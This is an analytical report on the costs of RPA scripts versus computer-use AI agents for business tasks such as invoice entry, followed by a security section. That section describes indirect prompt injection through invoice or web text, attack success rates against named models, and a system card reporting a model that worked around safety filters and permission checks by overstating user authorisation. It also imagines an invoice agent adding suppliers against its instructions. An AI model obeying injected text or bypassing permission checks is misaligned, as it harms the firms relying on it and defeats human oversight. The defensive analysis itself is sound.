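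*Robotic Process Automation and Enterprise Systems*, a peer-reviewed cost model, finds that RPA, an enterprise system or manual work can each be cheapest, depending on the number of transactions and the complexity of the process.

### Pricing the mammogram reports

Schulz and colleagues measured the running costs of a script and an agent that fetched the same reports. The script cost $0.030 a report and the agent $0.187, a difference of $0.157. Suppose a clinic fetches reports from a laboratory's portal, and each redesign of the portal breaks the script. I assume each repair costs $300, a little under a day's pay for an analyst earning $80,000 a year. If the agent handles the new portal without help, its extra running cost reaches $300 after about 1,900 reports (300 ÷ 0.157). The agent is therefore cheaper if the clinic fetches fewer reports than that between redesigns.

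Errors change the result a lot. Over the 142 wanted reports, the script made five mistakes and the agent made 16. The table assumes that a person needs about six minutes, or $5, to find and fix each mistake.

| Cost per report | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $0.030 | $0.187 |
| Errors, at $5 each | $0.176 | $0.563 |
| Total before building and repairs | $0.206 | $0.750 |

The gap is now $0.544 per report, and the agent is cheaper only for about the first 550 reports. Its mistakes cost three times as much as its computing. If a repair takes two hours and costs about $95, the two break-even points fall to roughly 600 and 175 reports.

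The 69 patients had 71 wanted reports from 2024 and 2025, or about three a month. If these patients were the clinic's whole caseload, the clinic would take 15 years to reach 550 reports. The agent would be a much better choice than the script, but having the doctor download the reports would probably be better than either, since 71 downloads at three minutes each take less than four hours.

The researchers had few keys for the agent's model, each with a daily quota, so the agent processed at most 16 patients a day and needed five days for each round. Without the quotas, one round would have taken the agent four hours and the script 18 minutes. At the agent's speed, the invoice firm's 270 daily invoices would take 15 and a half hours, which barely fits between the end of one working day and the start of the next.

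### What model calls cost in late 2026

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about four characters long in English, and they count screenshots in tokens too. The model in the mammogram study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was still on sale in November 2026 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, according to Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026). OpenAI charges the same for input and $0.50 for output on GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model. If an agent used as many tokens on Luna, each report would cost at most a quarter more, and the money that paid for 1,900 reports would pay for at least about 1,500.

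Stronger models cost 10 to 100 times as much per token. Schulz and colleagues did not separate model calls from cloud computing in their $0.187 figure, so an estimate for a stronger model has to start from the number of tokens used rather than multiply that figure by 10 to 100.

Suppose the invoice firm's agent needs 20 turns to enter an invoice and sends 10,000 input tokens each time. About 4,500 of them describe the actions the agent can take, based on the figure for computer-use tools in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Instructions take another 1,000, and the three latest screenshots take an assumed 1,500 each. If the model writes 200 tokens per turn, one invoice uses 200,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens. For comparison, an agent running on GPT-5 used about 143,000 tokens per task in a 2026 test on phone apps.

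Much of each request repeats the one before it, and providers charge less for repeated text. Anthropic usually charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, and a tenth of the normal price or less to read it again. The "with caching" column assumes that four fifths of each request repeats and that the agent stores the rest. The last column shows how many invoices it takes for the agent's extra cost to equal one $300 repair, compared with a script that costs 3 cents per invoice.

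| Model | Price per million tokens (input, output) | Cost per invoice, no caching | Cost per invoice, with caching | Invoices per $300 repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10, $0.50 | $0.02 | $0.01 | No limit |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1, $5 | $0.22 | $0.09 | 5,400 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2, $10 | $0.44 | $0.17 | 2,100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4, $20 | $0.88 | $0.31 | 1,060 |
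| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10, $50 | $2.20 | $0.74 | 420 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10, $50 | $2.20 | $0.86 | 360 |

These are estimates for an invented task, and a form that needs 40 turns would cost at least twice as much. Here, the choice of model affects the running cost more than anything else, and an agent on the cheapest model costs less to run than the script did.

A cheaper model saves money only if its extra mistakes cost less than the difference in price. Luna saves about 16 cents an invoice compared with Sonnet 5.5. About three extra mistakes per hundred invoices would cancel that saving at $5 an error, and about one in 300 would at $50 an error. At the large company that Wornow and colleagues describe, one wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $10,000 an error, one extra mistake per 10,000 invoices adds a dollar to the cost of every invoice, which is more than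 the strongest model costs per invoice with caching.

Anthropic halves its prices for large batches of requests that can wait, but this discount doesn't help an agent, even one that works overnight. An agent has to see the result of each click before it can choose the next, so it can't send its requests in advance. Anthropic's own hosted agents don't get the discount for this reason. They also cost an extra $0.08 per hour of running time, which adds less than half a cent to a 200-second task.

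Model prices can change faster than a firm can plan. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80 percent, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. GPT-6 Luna then came out at half that input price. OpenAI also cut its mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to $2 and $12 in July, and it charges $1 and $5 for GPT-6.1 Terra. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 and $3.75, but Morph reports that its price will double on 1 January 2027.

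The price of running a script has also fallen. Microsoft's list price in February 2026 was around $150 a month for an unattended Power Automate bot and around $15 per user for an attended licence, according to Hidata's vendor guide *RPA vs AI in 2026* (2026). An unattended bot therefore cost about $1,800 a year, compared with the $15,000 or less that the HfS report gave for a robot in 2012.

### A busy form and a rarely used portal

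The invoice firm enters about 5,400 invoices a month, so a $150 monthly licence costs 2.8 cents per invoice, close to the running cost in the mammogram study. Over a year of 67,500 invoices, the script's licence costs $1,800, while an agent on Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $11,600 in model calls. The difference would pay for 33 repairs to the script at $300 each, or one every seven or eight working days. Accounting programs rarely change their invoice forms that often, so the script is cheaper to run.

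Suppose the same firm looks up payments on a customer's web portal ten times a week, or 500 times a year. The agent's model calls cost about $86 a year. A script can use idle time on the bot the firm already has, so running it costs almost nothing. But in tests by Zhang and colleagues, scripts on public websites broke at a rate of about 25% a month, which means about three repairs a year, or $900. Even if the agent got five more lookups per hundred wrong than the script, the errors would add only $125, bringing its total to about $211 a year, much less than the script's $900.

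A firm that needed a separate licence for the portal would pay $3.60 per lookup before any repairs, nearly as much as it would pay a clerk to do the lookup in five minutes.

Building costs also favor the agent for small jobs, but they matter little for large ones. In the comparison with UiPath, the invoice script took 240 minutes to build and the agent took 15. At $47 an hour, that is about $190 and $12. Over 500 lookups, the building cost comes to 38 cents per lookup for the script and about 2 cents for the agent. Over a year of invoices, the script's building cost is under a third of a cent per invoice, which is too little to be a reason to choose an agent.

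These costs don't include checking. If a clerk spends two minutes comparing each of the agent's entries with the original invoice, checking costs $1.58 per invoice, about nine times as much as the model calls. The agent saves money at this volume only if the firm checks just a sample. Checking one entry in 20 costs 8 cents per invoice, but a sample that small can miss rare and expensive mistakes. A script's entries need checking too, though they are more predictable after a month without a screen change.

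### Scripts that a model writes

An agent can do a task a few times, write a script from what it did, and come back when the script breaks. The firm then doesn't have to pay a person to write the script or pay for a model to make every click.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind in *AutoRPA*. An agent carries out a task, and a second model rewrites each action so that it doesn't depend on the exact screen. For example, "Click element 2" becomes code that looks for an editable field with the text "password". A third model combines these steps into one script, adds conditions and loops, and leaves blanks for values such as names and dates.

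The system then runs the script on all the example tasks it has seen. When the script fails, the agent finishes the task from that point, and the third model uses the record of the agent's steps to correct the script. If the script still fails after three rewrites, the system leaves that kind of task to the agent.

The table gives the results with GPT-5 on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 kinds of task in phone apps.

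| Method | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent every time | 74.1% | 142,500 | 8.6 min |
| Script, with the agent for tasks it can't handle | 75.9% | 30,600 | 4.4 min |
| Script alone | 70.7% | 6,200 | 2.7 min |

The first two methods differ by two tasks out of 116, so they perform about equally well. Chen and colleagues report token savings of 82 to 96 percent. The 96 percent figure is for scripts alone. With GPT-5 and the agent as a fallback, the saving was 79 percent. The table leaves out the tokens used to write the scripts.

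The success rate with GPT-4.1 fell from 51.7 to 32.5 percent when the third model wrote the script without an agent's run to work from. The method also needs several examples of each task, a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, and the element tree, so it would not work as it stands on a remote desktop that shows only a picture.

Writing the scripts can be expensive. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, measured the cost on seven kinds of task in phone apps, LibreOffice and a discussion site, using three small models. The researchers accepted a script only if it reproduced three recorded agent runs, and 11 of 20 attempts passed.

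Six of the successful scripts ran on 30 new inputs each and completed 178 of the 180 tasks, while the agent completed 157 of the same tasks. On one calendar task, the script succeeded 30 times out of 30 and the agent 14 times. The scripts saved as many tokens as it took to write them after about 1.4 to 15.5 uses, or 4 to 19 uses if the tokens from the three recorded agent runs are included.

Those figures leave out failed attempts. With DeepSeek Flash, one of the models, a typical failed attempt used 1.7 million tokens and a typical successful one 259,000, because the system kept trying to repair scripts that never worked. If 55 percent of attempts succeed, there are on average 0.82 failures for each success (1 ÷ 0.55 − 1). Producing one working script would then take an average of 259,000 + 0.82 × 1,700,000, or about 1.65 million tokens. A script that saves 50,000 tokens per use, roughly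 what the memo-writing script saved with that model, would need 33 uses to make up for this, compared with five if there were no failures.

At Sonnet 5.5's input price, 1.65 million tokens cost $3.30. A stronger model might use more or fewer tokens, but the bill would still be small compared with the pay of an analyst who spends an hour reading the new script before it runs on the accounts. The tokens and the analyst's hour cost about $50 per repair, compared with $300 when a person does all the work. With repairs at $50, a script is cheaper than the Sonnet agent if it lasts about 350 invoices. At $300, it has to last 2,100.

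A script for the customer's portal would last about 170 lookups before it broke and save around $29 in model calls, which would cover the cost of the tokens but not the analyst's hour. A firm that skipped the review could justify scripts for much smaller jobs, but it would risk a silent error in each one.

Ming and colleagues also built a system that decides when a script is worth writing. It estimates how often a task will recur from how often it has come up so far, and caps that estimate at the number of times the script is likely to work before the screen changes. It writes the script only if the expected savings exceed the expected cost, including failures. A separate limit keeps total spending within 25 percent of what the agent alone would have cost.

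In simulations based on real records of when tasks arrived, the system used 17.3 percent fewer tokens than running the agent every time. This is far below the savings in *AutoRPA*, probably because many tasks did not recur often enough for a script to save more tokens than it took to write. An accounts department, where most work repeats daily, should save more.

### Replaying a demonstration

*GPA* (Zhao, Liew and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Salesforce's research group that learns a task from one recording of a person doing it, then repeats the task without calling a large model.

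While the person works, the system saves a screenshot and the action for each step. It finds the buttons, fields and text in each screenshot and stores the element the person clicked along with its neighbours. Afterwards, a language model labels the steps and marks the values that will change between runs, such as the amount on an invoice.

When the system replays the task, small models on the user's own computer look for the stored element in the current screenshot. If several elements look alike, the system uses neighbouring elements to tell them apart. On a form with five identical check boxes, it can pick the one next to the word "Edit". It also compares the distances between elements with those in the recording to detect whether the window has been resized. It clicks only when its confidence passes a threshold. Otherwise it waits a second and looks again, and after a fixed number of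 tries it stops with an error.

The experiment compared GPA with an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro that received the same demonstration in the form of written instructions. The 16 tasks included booking flights, submitting expense claims and filling in SAP forms.

| | GPA | Gemini 3 Pro agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 100% | 89.4% |
| Average time | 33.7 s | 329.3 s |
| Tasks completed, longer tasks only | 100% | 87.6% |
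| Average time, longer tasks only | 41.0 s | 383.2 s |

Sixteen tasks are a small sample, and Salesforce's researchers both built the system and chose the tasks. The tenfold difference in speed is still large and similar to the thirteenfold difference in the mammogram study. GPA sends no screenshots to an outside company, so a run has no cost per token. It finds elements using only the screen image, so it could in principle work on a remote desktop, where selectors can't.

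GPA can't reason, which limits the tasks it suits. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a pop-up calendar, where choosing a date requires working out which month is showing and how many clicks lead to the right month. GPA picks the right date only if it is the one in the recording. If Ledger's invoice form used such a calendar, the replay might click the same square every night and enter the wrong date without an error message. A date field that accepts typing avoids the problem.

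The comparison also doesn't measure what happens after a software update. GPA tolerates moved and resized elements, which should help, but a new required field would stop it or cause a worse failure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent could record the workflow again when it goes out of date. The closest evidence for this approach is the earlier test on updated phone apps, where a larger model that only checked and repaired recorded steps did nearly as well as one that controlled every step, with far fewer calls.

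### An agent that steers and code that does the critical steps

The agent in the mammogram study divided the work the other way round, so the model controlled the browser and fixed code handled the documents. Schulz and colleagues did not let the model extract reports with the browser library's general-purpose command, because it was slow and used up much of the token budget.

Their instructions also told the agent to list a patient's reports only once and handle each one exactly once, because agents that choose their own next step tend to loop. The agent logged in once per batch and stayed logged in. Its final answer had to follow a fixed format so that the surrounding program could check it. Each rule removes turns or decisions, which lowers the cost and gives the agent fewer chances to go wrong.

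The invoice firm can save even more by using a model only to read the invoices. Its clerks still copy each invoice into a template before the script can type it into Ledger, which takes a minute and costs 79 cents. A model can read the same invoice in one call of 5,000 input and 200 output tokens, which costs 1.2 cents on Sonnet 5.5. Reading an invoice doesn't require interacting with a screen, so the batch discount applies and lowers this to 0.6 cents.

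The table compares three arrangements over a year of 67,500 invoices, with one $150-a-month licence and four $300 repairs wherever there is a script.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Clerks fill in templates, script types into Ledger | $56,300 |
| Agent does everything on Sonnet 5.5 | $11,600 |
| Model reads the invoice, script types into Ledger | $3,400 |

The figures exclude the costs of development, exceptions, errors and checking. With a script alone, most of the money goes on reading the invoices, and both arrangements that use a model remove that cost. Having the model do the clicking as well adds about $8,000 a year. The model can misread an amount in either arrangement, but if it only reads the invoices and a script does the typing, the misreading happens at one known point, and ordinary code can compare the amount with the purchase order before the script types anything.

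A firm could also use a script for most invoices and send only the exceptions to an agent. If one invoice in ten stops the script, clerks handle 27 exceptions a day at five minutes each, which costs about $107. An agent on Opus 5.5 would cost about $8 a day to attempt all 27. If it settled half of them correctly and passed the rest to clerks, the firm would save around $45 a day, or $11,000 a year. The saving disappears if the agent guesses when it should ask a clerk, because wrong guesses cost the most on unusual invoices.

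### Upkeep claims and a pilot at IBM

Citigroup's *Computer use agents* argues that maintaining RPA can cost large companies millions, and that agents are about to deliver what RPA promised. At $300 a repair, a million dollars a year pays for about 3,300 repairs. That many repairs would take some 5,500 scripts if 5 percent broke each month, or 1,100 if a quarter did, as on public websites. A company with fewer scripts could still spend a million by paying a dozen people to monitor them. The claim about cost is plausible for the largest users but doesn't describe a typical customer. Citigroup was writing about start-ups that sell agents, from an investor's point of view.

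IBM's *From Benchmarks to Business Impact* (Shlomov, Oved and colleagues) is one of the more detailed accounts of an agent in a business setting. It describes a pilot of the Computer Using Generalist Agent (CUGA) at a company that handles recruitment for other companies. Recruiters there spend much of their time pulling figures from several systems, for instance to find out how quickly each source of candidates fills a job. The agent answers such questions in a chat window.

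Shlomov and colleagues report that IBM's method came close to the accuracy of agents built by hand for the same job, with up to 90 percent less development time and up to 50 percent less development cost. They call these results preliminary. They did not compare the method with RPA scripts, and the savings apply only to development. By the formula, halving the cost of an $80,000 project would save the invoice firm 59 cents per invoice in the first year, which is a large saving, but the firm would still have to pay for the agent's model calls.

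The agent also didn't operate a screen in this pilot, because IBM switched off its browser control for governance reasons and gave it 13 read-only APIs instead. The test set had 26 tasks. According to the paper, the agent was still on its way to full deployment, although the subtitle includes the words "Enterprise Production". The early RPA studies had faults, but they counted work in live systems. IBM's pilot is evidence that an agent can be quick to set up where APIs exist, but it doesn't show how cheaply an agent can replace a bot that works only through a screen.

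### What UiPath's sales show

RPA vendors now sell agents alongside their bots. Microsoft offers computer use in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, and SS&C Blue Prism launched WorkHQ in April 2026. These launches suggest what vendors expect customers to buy, but only customers' own figures could show whether the products save them money.

UiPath's sales are a better guide to what customers have done so far. Dina (2026) reports in *UiPath expects to pass $2B in annual recurring revenue next quarter* that revenue in the quarter to 31 October 2026 rose 12 percent from a year earlier to $461 million. Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of UiPath's current subscriptions and support contracts, grew 12 percent to $1.998 billion. Existing customers spent 8 percent more than a year before.

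Based on these figures, recurring revenue was about $1.78 billion a year earlier, so it grew by about $214 million. Existing customers added about $143 million of that and new customers about $71 million. Existing customers as a group would not be spending more with the company if they were dropping its bots in large numbers.

But growth is far below the 81 percent of UiPath's last year before it listed, and the total covers everything UiPath sells, including AI agents and testing software. Total recurring revenue grew by $214 million over the year, so if the newer AI products added more than that, revenue from everything else, bots included, shrank. The published total doesn't show whether this happened. UiPath's chief executive, Daniel Dines, says that companies need "exactness, governance, and trust" as AI takes on harder work, and that this favours UiPath. He has an obvious interest in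 saying so, but the cost sums give his view some support, since by those sums it is cheaper to keep a script for frequent, stable work even after a firm has bought an agent.

Licence revenue is also slow to reflect changes in how firms work. One customer can keep paying for 50 bots until its contract ends while an agent does half their work. Another can run more scripts than ever because a model now writes them, which would leave less work for the people who used to write and repair them.

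## Security and oversight of bots and agents that hold a login

Any program that enters invoices through Ledger's screens needs a Ledger account, and it can do whatever that account allows. The firm can read every step of a script in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the firm has to rely more on limiting what the account can do and checking what the agent has done.

### Scripts with too much access

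The quickest way to set up a bot is to give it an employee's login. Forrester's *Will RPA Platforms Remain Relevant?* lists handling these credentials safely among the governance problems that RPA vendors have faced for over a decade. If the invoice bot logs in as one of the clerks, it can add suppliers and change their bank details, although it only needs to enter invoices. Ledger's records then show her name on the bot's entries as well as her own. When she leaves, the firm must either close the account, which stops the bot, or keep a former employee's login open.

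A bot also repeats a bad rule until somebody notices. O2's bot, for example, shipped a phone for every duplicate order. A US government guide to RPA warns that a single automation can process "batches of tens of thousands of transactions".

Eulerich, Gruene and Wood (2024) set out controls for these risks in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation*, written for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). COSO is funded by five accounting and auditing associations, and companies commonly use its framework to design internal controls. They recommend that a firm keep a list of all its unattended bots and restrict who can edit their code. The person who changes a script should not be the one who puts it into live use, and the logs should let an auditor retrace everything an unattended bot did.

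The invoice firm could give its bot a separate Ledger account that can only create invoices, and keep the password in the credential store. Each evening, it could also check that the bot's entries in Ledger add up to the same total as the clerks' templates, for example £111,375 for 270 invoices. A duplicate entry or a wrong amount would make the totals differ, but swapped dates would not.

Code review works well for scripted bots because their steps are fixed. If no step opens the supplier list, the reviewer knows the bot won't open it.

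### A government programme with 119 bots

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, had similar rules but did not follow them. Its inspector general published an audit of the bots, *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024).

The US General Services Administration had 119 active bots in December 2022. Its policy required monitoring that would raise an alert if a bot read or moved more data than it was authorised to, but staff never built it. The people who ran the bots were supposed to review the activity logs every week but had no access to them. The required annual reviews did not happen either.

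Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic, and in February 2023 the agency dropped all three. The managers may have been right about the workload, since reviewing logs for 119 bots would take about 60 hours a week, more than one full-time job, if each bot's weekly review took half an hour. The auditors objected that GSA had weakened its rules in response to their questions without fully assessing which controls it needed.

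GSA had also retired 24 bots, which 56 people had been responsible for running. Fifty-five of them kept their access beyond the 14-day limit the auditors applied. Seven kept access for almost ten months to a bot that had handled personal data. The programme's director said that when the programme began, nobody had considered how to retire a bot.

The auditors described risks rather than actual damage. GSA replied that its controls made it technically impossible for a bot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed. The inspector general's website lists four of the seven recommendations as still open.

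### Text on the screen that acts as an instruction

A script that copies an invoice's text can't obey it. An agent's model receives the firm's instructions and the contents of the screen together, and it may treat a sentence in the invoice as another instruction. If somebody emails a bill with a line asking the reader to update the supplier's bank account, a clerk would probably be suspicious, but an agent might make the change.

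The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes prompt injection as an attack in which malicious instructions reach an agent indirectly, for example through text hidden in a website or database. It is hard to prevent because neither the user nor the developer controls that content. An accounts mailbox is an easy target because anyone can send it an invoice.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. Legitimate companies' services can also give agents unexpected instructions. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the Chinese cloud provider had been sending agents prompts to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop.

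### How often the attacks work

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, held a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final message. In the computer-use scenarios, 3.13 percent of attempts succeeded overall, compared with 1.1 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

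The competitors had an advantage over an attacker who emails a malicious invoice, because they could see the agent's earlier steps and knew exactly which action to trigger. But their success rate also counts failed experiments, so it understates what a skilled attacker could do with repeated tries.

Somebody trying to cheat the invoice firm can send many emails. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99 percent of the time, so the model resisted some attacks consistently.

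Working through a screen can make a model more vulnerable to attack. VentureBeat compares two of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. In a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attacks was 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

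*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web agents on 1,024 tasks. It started with a fixed attack on each task, then revised it up to 64 times in response to what the agent did. The last column covers only attacks that tried to change something in the application, as altering a supplier's bank details would.

| Model | Original attack | After up to 64 attempts | After up to 64 attempts, changes to the application only |
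|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

All five models look about equally safe against the original attacks. After the attacks are revised, their success rate for changes to the application is more than ten times as high against Kimi K2 as against Sonnet 5. A firm that tests its agent only with known attacks would therefore learn little about which model to buy.

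Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against browser agents running Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 test scenarios, though by the same arithmetic as for clean runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2 percent. On a broader Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

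An attack may also be harder to resist if it asks for something close to the agent's real task. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested this on agents that call tools rather than operate a screen. On one of its two test sets, attacks with a predetermined goal succeeded on the first try less than 1 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks that steered the agent to a wrong result close to its real task succeeded 3.4 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 13.7 percent against Sol. With three tries, the rates rose to 7.5 and 32.4 percent. For the invoice firm, such an attack might make the agent enter the right invoice with the wrong amount, which looks like normal work.

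### Agents that do more than the firm asked

An agent can exceed its instructions even when no one has attacked it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, or launched helper agents with those checks turned off. Anthropic found that the model did this to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

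When a supplier isn't on the list, the invoice agent might do something similar and add the supplier to finish the job, instead of leaving the invoice for a clerk as instructed. At 20 turns per invoice, the agent makes 5,400 model calls a day, so a rate of 0.01 percent would mean about one such event every two days. Anthropic's figure comes from its own staff's use, so the rate for invoices could be much higher or lower.

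Reviewing the agent's instructions before it starts doesn't rule this out, because they describe what the agent should do, and two runs with the same instructions can differ. The firm can be sure only that the agent won't do what its account doesn't allow. An agent that writes a script avoids much of this problem, because an analyst can review and approve the script like any other.

### Six controls on the invoice agent

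The table shows how six common controls deal with three possible failures, and how much of the clerks' time each control takes. The agent might read £412.50 as £472.50, change a supplier's bank details because a line in an email told it to, or add an unknown supplier by itself.

| Control | Wrong amount | Changed bank details | Added supplier | Clerks' time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account that can only create invoices | Missed | Blocked | Blocked | None extra |
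| Password hidden from the model | Missed | Missed | Missed | None |
| Approval of the 27 largest payments | Missed, as the bill is small | Caught if the payment is large and the clerk checks the account | Caught if the payment is large | 54 minutes |
| Session replay | Visible if somebody looks | Visible if somebody looks | Visible if somebody looks | 3 hours to view everything |
| Comparing Ledger's records with purchase orders | Caught if there is an order | Caught only if the check covers supplier records | Caught, as there is no order | 27 minutes |
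| Checking one entry in 20 | 5% chance | 5% chance at best | 5% chance | 27 minutes |

Least privilege means giving an account only the rights it needs. It takes no extra time here because clerks already handle unknown suppliers. The firm should also limit the agent's mailbox, since an agent that can read email but not send it can't forward the firm's invoices to a stranger. Least privilege doesn't help with mistakes in work the agent is allowed to do, and an older accounting program may not let the firm separate these rights.

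According to Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation at scale*, the company's agents can log in with stored, encrypted credentials that the model never sees. This prevents an attacker from tricking the model into revealing the credentials, but once the agent has logged in, a malicious instruction can still make it act in the open session on the attacker's behalf.

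Approving every invoice would take a clerk nine hours a day at two minutes each. At thirty seconds each, it would take two and a quarter hours, but the clerk would probably start approving without looking. Limiting approval to the largest tenth of payments takes 54 minutes at two minutes each, although an attacker can avoid it by sending small bills. Approving deletions should take very little time because the agent rarely needs to delete anything.

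The approval screen should show the original invoice and the bank details stored in Ledger, not the agent's summary. The successful attacks in the competition usually left no trace in the agent's final message, so a clerk who read only that message would have approved them.

Session replay lets somebody see what the agent saw and did. Microsoft's version stores screenshots, the position and time of each action, and the number of times the agent asked a person for help. Reviewing a day's 5,400 screenshots at two seconds each would take three hours, and Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long for people to inspect effectively. Replay is more useful for investigating a problem that another check has found. Customers can keep Microsoft's logs for as little as seven days, and a log kept that briefly would be gone if a supplier complained about a late payment after 20 working days.

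After each run, ordinary code compares the saved entries with purchase orders. It reads the entries from Ledger's database or an exported report, so it doesn't depend on the agent's view of the screen. It also finds invoices that the agent reported as saved but Ledger never stored. The table assumes that 2 percent of entries fail the comparison and that a clerk spends five minutes on each. The firm also needs an independent source for the amounts. The clerks' templates used to provide one, but the firm loses it when the agent reads the invoices itself, so a person has to check bills without a purchase order in case they are forged.

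Sampling is good for estimating an error rate but poor at catching a single fraud. If 1 percent of entries are wrong, a reviewer who checks 13 or 14 a day has about a 13 percent chance of finding at least one error on a given day and a 93 percent chance over 20 working days. A single forged invoice has only a 5 percent chance of being in the sample.

Together, the selective approvals, database comparison and sampling take 108 minutes a day, or 8 percent of the 22.5 hours that the three clerks used to spend on invoices. That costs about $85 a day, or 32 cents per invoice, nearly twice the estimated 17 cents for calls to Sonnet 5.5.

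### What auditors expect

COSO followed its guidance on bots with *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), which advises firms to consider first whether ordinary automation would be more reliable, and to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence. The guidance is not legally binding, but it gives companies and auditors a shared way to decide how much evidence an AI-made entry needs.

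The amount of evidence a company needs about an AI system depends on whether managers rely on it. If the AI matches accounting entries to their supporting documents and a manager approves them using only its output, the company is relying on the AI as part of its controls over financial reporting. The company should record the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. If an employee repeats the matching on all or some of the entries and documents the review, the company may need less evidence about the AI.

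COSO gives the example of an agent that posts a match to the accounts automatically only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the item breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, followed by extra sampling. These rules would send many doubtful invoices to the clerks, but they wouldn't stop an agent from posting a wrong match with high confidence, and agents in the office-software tests rarely reported their own errors.

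A separate login for each bot or agent also makes an audit easier. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, has updated its standards on analysing data with software. For example, an auditor who pulls out every transaction that one person processed has to consider whether those items point to errors or weak controls. The auditor can examine the invoice agent's entries in the same way if the agent has its own account, but cannot easily separate them from a clerk's if the two share a login. According to the SEC, the changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. According to the Federal Register notice, they do not specifically cover AI.

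Only 21 percent of organisations have a mature governance model for autonomous agents, according to Deloitte, which sells advice on governing them.

The mammogram study shows how a shared login can cause problems even with permission. The script and the agent that Schulz and colleagues built both used the doctor's credentials for the laboratory's portal. The doctor had authorised this, and the patients had agreed to the research. To comply with Brazil's data protection law, the researchers collected only the data they needed.

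Both versions also downloaded a few documents they shouldn't have, and the laboratory's records would presumably show the doctor opening them. If a patient asked who had viewed a file, the laboratory could not tell from the login whether it was the doctor, the script or the agent. A separate account that could only download reports would solve this, but the laboratory would have to create it.
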